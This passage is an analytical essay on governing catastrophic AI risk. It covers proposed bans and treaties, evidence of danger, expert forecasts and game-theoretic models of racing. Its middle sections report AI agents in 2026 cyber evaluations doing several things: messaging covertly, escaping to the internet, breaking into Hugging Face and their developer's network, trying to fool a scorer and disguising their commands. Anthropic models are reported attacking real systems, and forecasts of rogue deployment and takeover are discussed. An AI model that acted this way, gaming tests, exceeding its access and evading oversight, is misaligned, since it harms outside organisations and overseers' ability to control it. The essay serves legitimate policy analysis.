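In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, published in TIME on 17 September 2026, Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü argued that governments had managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and had to do the same for AI. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü is a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Robinson had supported an international AI safety body for some time. In *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders'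 call for global governance of AI*, she repeated a demand that The Elders, a group of former leaders and other public figures, first made in May 2023.

Six days after the TIME article, Miotti called for an outright ban in the same magazine. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Under the plan in his June essay, the United States would first prohibit superintelligence at home, then form a group of countries that did the same and checked on one another. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members could impose export controls or sanctions, or share intelligence. Browne has a similar plan, in which Britain would ban superintelligence at home and then recruit other states.

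Miotti and Browne both argue that no country has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. That is probably true, but a government may believe that its own laboratories could control it. An American ban before any agreement would also face the objection that China would use the time to catch up. Britain would risk less by going first, but a British ban would achieve less because most frontier development happens elsewhere.

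Others that month called for action in general. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), the lawyers Koh and Walton urged international legal efforts to regulate AI. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that "delay only benefits the massive tech companies, their owners and enablers" (New Vision, *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief*, 2026). A week later he called companies' self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026). After world leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, welcomed their words but said that the urgency required practical solutions (*Statement: World leaders at the UN call to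 rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

People who support early action thus disagree about what to do. A government could endorse Robinson's safety body or Türk's call for regulation and still reject Miotti's ban.

### Lost benefits, war and the abuse of power

Critics of a ban object first to what it would sacrifice. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They reply that people could keep using existing models, and that the technical body could allow even large training runs for safe purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine. But these exemptions are for specialised systems and would not cover a more capable general model that was also good at finding drugs. The world might go for decades without whatever such models could discover.

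The ban might also outlast the danger. Scher and colleagues would lift it once researchers had a multi-year record of solving control problems and agreed that their methods worked. Since the council acts by consensus, either member could keep the limits in force after the other thought them unnecessary. A country that was behind when the ban began would have a motive to do so. The conditional treaty mostly avoids this problem, because developers keep working unless an institute objects. But it carries a greater risk that the objection comes too late.

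The provisions on force are the most alarming part of the draft. A government might bomb a data centre because of mistaken intelligence, just as the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that did not exist. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, so a country outside the treaty could treat the strike as an act of war. The legal basis is also disputed. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases in which "an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack.

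Scher and colleagues answer that states already sabotage and attack rivals' facilities without a treaty. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iranian centrifuges, and both countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Some strategists expect governments to sabotage rivals' AI projects with or without a treaty. Scher and colleagues think written rules would deter violators more clearly and make abuse less likely. They also think an attacker could disable most data centres without much harm to people nearby.

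The reply is somewhat persuasive for small countries, but much less so for the United States and China, which the treaty would most need to restrain. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China both do, so neither could safely bomb the other's data centres. If one of them cheated, the other would probably have to rely on sanctions or sabotage, or abandon the treaty and resume the race. Miotti's list of responses leaves out military force, which makes his plan less dangerous but gives a determined government less reason to obey. The conditional treaty leaves enforcement to each state. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share of AI's benefits the most promising ways to attract members, but they propose no penalty for a government that ignores the institutes.

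Finally, whoever ran the monitoring could misuse it. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, officials would know where every large group of AI chips was and which researchers worked on what. They might also be able to switch chips off remotely. Two governments would control the system, and one is an authoritarian state with extensive experience of surveillance. Smaller countries could join debates when invited but would have no vote on the council.

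Scher and colleagues think the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps ten people or fewer would control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and shared control as safeguards, and their draft protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. Chinese and American officials would also watch each other. That might keep either government from using the inspectors against its rival, but it would do little to protect a researcher whose own government wanted an excuse to monitor her.

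People who expect superintelligence soon may accept these powers as the lesser danger, but those who think it unlikely would get very little in return and have good reason to prefer a treaty limited to audits until an institute finds a danger. Even that treaty would give officials access to the world's most valuable models. Scholefield and colleagues recommend that an international body carry out the inspections, partly because states would suspect one another of abusing this access.

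## Whether catastrophic AI risk is still theoretical

Governments would find it easier to choose between a ban, a treaty with a trigger and no treaty if they agreed on how real the danger is. The evidence is much stronger for some dangers than for others. AI has already done harm. Criminals use it for fraud, and in 2026 models being tested broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. Developers have shown that models can do dangerous things, such as finding previously unknown flaws in widely used software, although nobody has yet used those abilities to kill large numbers of people. Human extinction and a permanent loss of control have only been forecast.

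### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early on thin evidence may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for strong evidence, serious harm may occur before any protection is in place.

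Acting too early and waiting too long are both harder to recover from when the remedy is a treaty. A legislature can repeal a bad law by itself, but countries can correct a bad treaty only by agreeing again. Governments that wait for conclusive evidence must still negotiate a treaty once they have it.

Waiting helps only if the evidence improves, and Bengio and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that it will. They wrote that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in the tests, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release. Even so, in February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, though the systems were improving at relevant skills such as working on their own. Five months later, OpenAI disclosed an incident that bears directly on that judgment.

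### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of the test's 898 problems, the model gets a program with a known weakness and must write an attack that retrieves a hidden piece of text as proof that the attack worked. There were 198 problems that no OpenAI model had solved, and some may be impossible. To see what the models could do at full strength, OpenAI left off many of the safeguards it puts on its public products.

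The models ran as agents, which carry out long series of actions on a computer without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available, played a smaller part. The order of events comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a full technical report, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

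| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another during training and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw both kinds of activity late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over a shared internal service | Staff on call looked into an alert and let testing continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Engineers rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and testing resumed |
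| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, got back onto the internet and found exposed Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI did not realise what was happening |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's servers and spread through them | Hugging Face contained the attack and announced it on 16 July |
| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own network and took over a research cluster | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |

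OpenAI did not know at first that it was responsible for the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and went public the next day. In that first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to steal the test's answers.

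OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, to examine what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. The groups reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending some 70,000 messages, and that 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood, the agents had worked out within four hours how to fake the answer to any problem in the test. But some had read a paper about ExploitGym, and they believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not raise their scores.

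The agents also tried to hide their cheating. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, describes these as small and relatively obvious experiments. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but the same tricks would mislead a person reading the logs. The investigators saw no agent succeed in rewriting past records, though they could not rule this out for the days after 13 July.

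Some agents read the message board, described the hacking as unethical and refused to take part. Another noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and paused, but continued after a different agent posted "GO".

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on other companies' services. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and the attack did no physical harm.

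Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they stopped the tests, shut down the research model and encrypted it. People could still switch the agents off, but nobody at OpenAI knew they needed to until eleven days after the agents got back onto the internet.

### Security failure or misalignment

In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to the incident. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* treats it as one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to loss of control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intended. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It cautioned that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. It also noted that AI failures can cross borders and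 that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is a reason for governments to share reports even if they agree on nothing else.

The panel drew two lessons in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and led the *International AI Safety Report*, said researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He believes all three were now present together in a real system.

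Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) offer a narrower reading in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the system did what its makers had built it to do. OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They would make companies legally liable for such failures, which they think can be justified without invoking a contested catastrophe. They also object to treating the agents' written reasoning as the thoughts of a humanlike mind. A language model produces text that is plausible given its training data and the situation, so an agent's offer of a "sacrifice" for the group is weak evidence of a motive.

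Much of the evidence supports them. In the test, OpenAI asked models to attack software, included some problems that may have no solution, and left out the usual safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and controls, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

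Poor security explains how the agents got out better than it explains why so many tried. They began leaving messages in May, during training, weeks before the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI found that forbidden communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded the probing. The agents' task in the test was to attack a particular program, and nothing OpenAI has described suggests that they were told to attack another company or disguise their commands. But as Forlini points out, OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave them, which are an important piece of evidence.

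Which reading is correct affects what governments should do. If one company's carelessness was the cause, domestic liability and security rules could deal with most of the problem. If ordinary training tends to produce such behaviour, every frontier developer has the problem, including those in countries with weaker rules. Liability also works poorly for the largest dangers. The panel noted that an AI disaster could cost more than a single firm can pay, and a company that a smaller disaster would already bankrupt has little financial reason to guard against the worst outcomes.

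### Anthropic's incidents

Meta also reported such an incident, and Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic reported reviewing 141,006 test runs and finding six in which its Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

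The test machines had an open internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company, so these models did not have to escape. Their instructions said they had no internet access, and they mostly mistook real computers for part of the exercise. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it before the site's defences removed it about an hour later. In its reasoning, the model had acknowledged that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

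Three models responded differently to signs that a target was real. The oldest, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real company but continued. Mythos 5 considered that the target might be real, then convinced itself otherwise. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped. Newer models may therefore behave better, but Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that were not designed as an experiment.

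Anthropic first called the episode closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By then it also had to explain another incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. OpenAI's view changed in a similar way. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first treated the attack mainly as a security issue and later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

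Outsiders should not give these changes of view too much weight, since a company under investigation might rather talk about a puzzling model than about its own negligence. An Anthropic experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks in which cheating could earn a reward, then placed it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated outside companies. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The same model behaved better before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

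Cheating that goes unpunished in training can therefore lead a model to do much more serious things. The result is also somewhat reassuring, because developers can look for the faulty tasks and remove them, though they do so imperfectly. When Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for problems, and it admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings.

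### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

The evidence of dangerous ability is strongest for cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from wide release, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In the later OpenAI incident, agents found and used previously unknown flaws against a company that was defending itself. OpenAI had cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models carried out long, complex attacks, and wrote on 21 July that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings."

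Defenders can use the same abilities. A software company can use a model to find and fix a flaw before criminals learn of it, and Hugging Face used open-source AI models to contain and investigate the attack. Breaking into a technology company is also much easier than shutting down a country's electricity or water for long enough to kill many people. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable ability soon. Criminals or hostile states could then direct such attacks on purpose, even if someone had solved the problem of misaligned agents.

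The evidence in biology is more mixed. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British institute's summary of findings by Bengio and colleagues, reports that frontier models outscored experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. It also reports that major developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. But someone who can get good answers from a model may still fail in the laboratory.

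*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with the kind of laboratory tasks that virus research requires. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models from mid-2025 or ordinary internet sources. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the other group, a difference well within the range of chance. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. It is still much stronger evidence than the earlier hands-on studies, which were short or had no more than about ten participants.

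The trial is a good reason to doubt that the models of 2025 could turn anyone into a bioweapons maker, but it is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Anthropic's September *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* treats that model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold for biology, which covers help with known types of chemical and biological weapon. In November Anthropic judged that the more powerful Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Also in November, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models, with some help from specialised software, could design proteins that appeared to bind to their targets in laboratory tests.

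Designing a protein is very different from making a weapon, and developers may treat a model as dangerous only because they cannot prove it is safe. Most of the newer evidence also concerns models' knowledge or design ability, whereas Hong and colleagues measured what beginners could do with a model's help. Repeating their trial with current models would resolve more of the uncertainty than another written test.

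### What experts forecast

Experts' personal estimates of the risk of catastrophe vary widely. For *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues had two groups debate the risk over several months in 2022. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events, gave a median estimate of 0.38 per cent for human extinction from AI by 2100. The AI specialists' median was 3 per cent, and the debate did little to narrow the gap.

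Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. The survey predates the systems that caused the summer's incidents, so it is a poor guide to what the same researchers would say now.

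Some specialists have since become more worried. Cotra wrote in August 2026 that the Hugging Face attack felt more than halfway from the cheating she knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months frontier agents will probably be capable of a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. She thinks they could then draw in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its research. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on the company's systems.

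In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
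|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of human power | Varied with the question | 5% or 10% (median) |
| Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026 | Human extinction | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Cotra, August 2026 | Agents capable of a rogue deployment | Within six months | Likely |
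| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Within three years | High risk |

These estimates are not directly comparable. Cotra's six-month estimate refers to an ability, which agents could have without using it, or use without getting far. A reader of her essay listed ways AI might seize power, such as engineered pathogens, nuclear threats and armies of robots, and thought most would not be available so soon. "Halfway to takeover" also implies that the remaining steps are about as hard as those already taken, but holding power against people trying to take it back could be far harder than cheating on a test unobserved.

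Many of the people who warn most urgently chose to work on AI safety because they were already worried, so they are not a random sample. But Cotra had studied the transcripts closely, and Christiano described a mechanism that had just operated at OpenAI. The UN panel reported that some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible while others consider both highly unlikely, and concluded that "no reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available".

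### What would change people's minds

Forecasters have tried to find out which events would settle the dispute. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together a group worried about AI, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at around 20 per cent, and a group of sceptics, who put it at about 0.1 per cent. The most useful question about the years before 2030 was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the participants expected the answer to close only a small part of the gap between the two groups.

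The agents of July 2026 met part of that test. They acquired credentials, servers and administrator rights, and kept running for days while OpenAI's monitoring missed them. But OpenAI's account describes no model copying itself to outside computers, and the agents did not keep running after the company decided to stop them.

The incident counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that owners will switch off misbehaving systems early, because OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June and allowed the work to continue. The two researchers can fairly reply that ordinary precautions would probably have prevented the attack. That reply would not work if an agent stayed hidden inside a well-defended company after staff had tried to remove it. A new biology trial in which AI greatly improved novices' results would also weaken the sceptics' position, though it would not settle whether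 screening DNA orders is a better remedy than limiting models.

Advocates of an early treaty should worry less if successive generations of more capable models cheated less and hid less under close monitoring. A few uneventful years would not be enough to reassure them, because they expect a dangerous system to conceal itself. That makes their fear hard to disprove, but developers could make it easier to test by training hidden aims into some models and seeing whether outside auditors could find those aims without being told which models had them. If the auditors succeeded reliably, even with models more capable than today's, there would be much less reason to halt development in advance. Cotra's six-month forecast can be checked sooner, when it ends in February 2027.

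More evidence of danger may have less effect on the other two camps. Bessent's argument depends mainly on what China would do, so a Chinese laboratory that disclosed a similar incident and visibly slowed down would challenge it more than another American accident would. Proof that the leading laboratory could not control its best system would also challenge it, because a lead in that technology would be worth less. The Chatham House researchers are predicting how governments will behave, so a binding limit signed before any disaster would prove them wrong, however dangerous AI turned out to be.

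## How doubt about a danger weakens cooperation

Two governments can both fear an AI disaster and still race if each doubts that the other is frightened enough to stop. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show how much fear and how much confidence in the other side they would need to hold back.

### A game of racing and restraint

Suppose two states must each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race towards more powerful AI or restrain themselves. If both restrain themselves, each gets 3 points. A state that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0, and if both race, each gets 2. If anyone races, there is also a probability *p* of a disaster that costs each state 10 points. On average, a state can expect these results:

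| | The other restrains itself | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains itself | 3 | 0 − 10*p* |
| It races | 5 − 10*p* | 2 − 10*p* |

Racing brings a state 2 extra points whatever the other state does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Restraint prevents the disaster, saving 10*p* points on average, only if the other state also holds back, because one racer is enough to create the danger. When *p* is below 0.2, that saving is less than 2 points, so racing is always best. Both states therefore race and end up worse off than if both had held back, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

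When *p* is above 0.2, the states are in an assurance game, in which each prefers restraint to racing only if it trusts the other to hold back. If the chance that the other will hold back is *q*, restraint saves 10*pq* points on average and gives up 2, so it is worthwhile only if *q* is greater than 0.2 divided by *p*. A state should therefore hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will when *p* = 0.3, or more than 40 per cent sure when *p* = 0.5. Even a state certain that racing would bring disaster should race if it thinks the other has less than a 20 per cent chance of holding back, because it expects the disaster anyway.

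Now suppose one state believes that *p* is 0.3 and the other believes it is 0.1. The sceptical state will race whatever the other does, since racing gains it 2 points and it thinks restraint could save it at most 1. If the worried state knows this, it will race too. By its own estimate, it then gets −1 point instead of the 3 it would have got from mutual restraint.

Suspicion can have the same effect as real disagreement. Two governments might both privately believe that *p* is 0.3, but if each thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other is a sceptic, both will race. This suspicion grows when people publicly claim that a rival will never stop. A theoretical risk is harder to govern than an accepted one because each government has to judge the danger and also guess how the other has judged it.

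The sceptical state would still benefit from a treaty, since it values mutual restraint at 3 points and mutual racing at only 1. But it would break a treaty that had no penalties. A penalty of 1.5 points for racing would be enough to make it comply, provided it thought the other state was more likely than not to comply too. A treaty therefore has to rely more on penalties when its parties fear the disaster less.

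### How far the result depends on the numbers

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find the same switch in a more detailed model. Two countries race to develop AI that can replace human thought in most economic and military work. If either speeds up by neglecting safety, both bear the added risk. The gain from speeding up alone is the value of coming first rather than second, multiplied by the increase in the chance of coming first. If first place is worth 8 points more than second, and speeding up alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent, that country gains 2 points. Mutual caution becomes stable once the expected harm from the added risk exceeds that gain.

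The RAND model assumes that both governments see the same risks and rewards, so it leaves out the disagreement that made restraint fail in the simple game. Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose repeatedly, so that each can threaten to race forever if the other cheats. The threat works best while the final breakthrough seems far off and careful development brings good returns in the meantime. It weakens as the breakthrough approaches, because the winner may never face the punishment.

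Even a small probability of disaster can turn the race into an assurance game if the disaster is bad enough. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, calculates that if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, any probability above 10 per cent produces an assurance game. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. Similarly, if the loss from disaster in the simple game were 100 points instead of 10, the switching point would fall from 20 per cent to 2. The AI specialists' median extinction forecast of 3 per cent would then produce an assurance game, while the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent would not, though neither group was estimating the risk of a race in particular. One reader of the essay pointed out that leaders may weigh the outcomes differently. Someone in power who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing has a personal reason to gamble.

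The people who build these models choose the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gets an assurance game by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 points to 5, because cooperation would reduce several risks. At 3 points, mutual restraint would be worth the same as racing while the other side holds back. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives a reason to think the stakes favour restraint. States have a strategic motive to race only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that is also when the risks of war and loss of control are greatest. But a government that expects to control its own system may accept the military argument and dismiss the danger.

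Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. He assumes that the rival is already racing and that the winner takes nearly everything. Since a disaster would hurt both sides whoever caused it, each side expects the same harm from disaster whether it races or holds back, so a greater danger deters neither. The right-hand column of the table shows the same effect, because both rows subtract 10*p*. Tan therefore expects warning shots to fail. His result depends on a second racer adding no danger. In the simple game, if joining the race raised the probability of disaster by more than 20 percentage points, a state would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

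Developers who can watch each other and change speed may also be able to stop racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the danger depends on how far the leading developer has moved ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady pace. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is moderate, either racing or pacing is stable, and when it is high, only pacing is. Enough danger can end the race because a leader that pauses gives safety research time to catch up. The model describes two firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

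### Experiments with shared losses

Experimenters have tested parts of this reasoning with real money. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, students could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected less than €120, its members lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

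A high and undisputed risk made cooperation much more likely but did not guarantee it. Of the ten groups that played each version, five reached the target when the probability of loss was 90 per cent, one when it was 50 per cent, and none when it was 10 per cent. The failures at 10 per cent made financial sense, since a student who paid nothing would keep €36 on average, while one who paid a fair share kept €20. At 90 per cent, paying nothing left an average of only €4 if the group failed, yet half the groups still missed the target.

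*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) separated two kinds of doubt that people often confuse, doubt about how bad a disaster would be and doubt about how much restraint is needed to avoid it. The experiment put 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips worth 10 cents each and ten more worth €1 each. Every chip contributed returned 5 cents to each member of the group, but if the group contributed too few, every player lost money. Players first proposed a nonbinding group target and made nonbinding pledges, then contributed.

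In the basic version of the game, each player lost €15 unless the group contributed 150 chips. In the other versions, after everyone had contributed, a spinning wheel set the loss, the number of chips needed, or both. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), by the same two researchers, tested narrower ranges for the number of chips. Ten groups played each version.

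| Chips needed | Loss per player | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who contributed at least their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €15 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 25% |

Doubt about the threshold ruined cooperation, but doubt about the size of the loss did not. Players facing the widest range of possible thresholds proposed an average target of 166 chips, higher than the target proposed by players who knew the exact threshold, but they contributed only 77. The 2014 paper's results for a known threshold of 150 and for a range of 100–200 match those in the 2012 paper, so the two papers probably share those groups and are not fully independent tests.

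Each player's incentives explain why cooperation collapses. When a group knows it needs 150 chips and is about to reach that number, a player who withholds a €1 chip saves less than €1 and loses €15. When the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip within that range reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. Adding the 5 cents that every chip returns, the buyer gets back 20 cents for €1, although the group's ten members together gain €2. From these figures, Barrett and Dannenberg calculated that cooperation should fail once the range was wider than about 16 chips, and it broke down between ranges of 10 and 20.

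The finding about the size of the loss is weak evidence of how people behave when they suspect that there may be no disaster at all, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was well above the €5.25 that a player could save by refusing to pay a fair share. Milinski's groups are a better guide to how such people behave, since they faced a real chance of losing nothing.

Students playing for a few euros cannot show how often governments would fail to cooperate. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, the students could not lose their own money, because each had a separate €20 to cover losses. They played the real game once, and everyone had the same stakes. Governments deal with one another for decades and can punish cheats or compensate those who give up more, which should make cooperation easier. But no student wanted to dominate the rest of the group, as a government might, and that could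 make cooperation harder. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, a later study of such games, also questions the usual assumption that a single loss comes at the end and takes everything.

For AI, the most important omission may be that none of the games put someone who believed in the danger with someone who thought it was imaginary. All the students knew the odds and could watch the wheel spin. The results are better evidence about which doubts most weaken cooperation than about whether Washington and Beijing could agree.

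### Which doubts AI presents

AI involves every kind of doubt tested in these experiments. Nobody knows where the danger begins or can reliably estimate the odds of a catastrophe. The limits on training computation that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed differ by a factor of 10,000, and developers may recognise a dangerous capability only after building it, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, another laboratory study, doubt about the threshold was especially harmful when players did not know the probabilities of its possible values. Groups did better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute.

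Developers who don't know where the danger line lies are tempted to take one more step. Suppose each advance in AI gains 1 point and crossing the line loses 10. If everyone knows where the line is, nobody has a reason to cross it. If it is equally likely to lie at any of the next 20 steps, the next step carries a 5 per cent risk, an expected loss of half a point, and so seems worth taking. Each safe step makes the next one riskier, but the expected loss stays below the gain until ten steps have been taken safely. A developer that follows this reasoning has a 50 per cent chance of crossing the line.

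The comparison with climate change is imperfect because contributions in the chip game add up, so a generous player can make up for one who gives little. In AI, a single developer might cross the danger threshold. If all other states are holding back, each state has a strong reason to comply, because its own restraint is decisive. But if one state races, the others' restraint may achieve nothing.

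People can also tolerate more doubt about the threshold when they stand to lose more. If each player's potential loss in the chip game had been €150 instead of €15, the breaking point would have been a range of about 158 chips instead of 16, so even the widest range in the experiments would have been narrow enough for cooperation. A government might accept a cautious limit without knowing exactly where the danger starts if it is convinced that superintelligence could kill everyone, but it has much less reason to if it doubts the catastrophe.

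Negotiators can agree on an exact legal limit, such as 10²⁴ operations, without knowing what would happen if someone exceeded it slightly. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that with a known catastrophic threshold, "nature herself enforces an agreement". When the threshold is uncertain, states must enforce the agreement themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend measures such as the trade restrictions that made it costly to stay out of the treaty protecting the ozone layer. Scher and colleagues' proposed ban on selling AI chips to non-members would work similarly.

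### When knowing more makes a race worse

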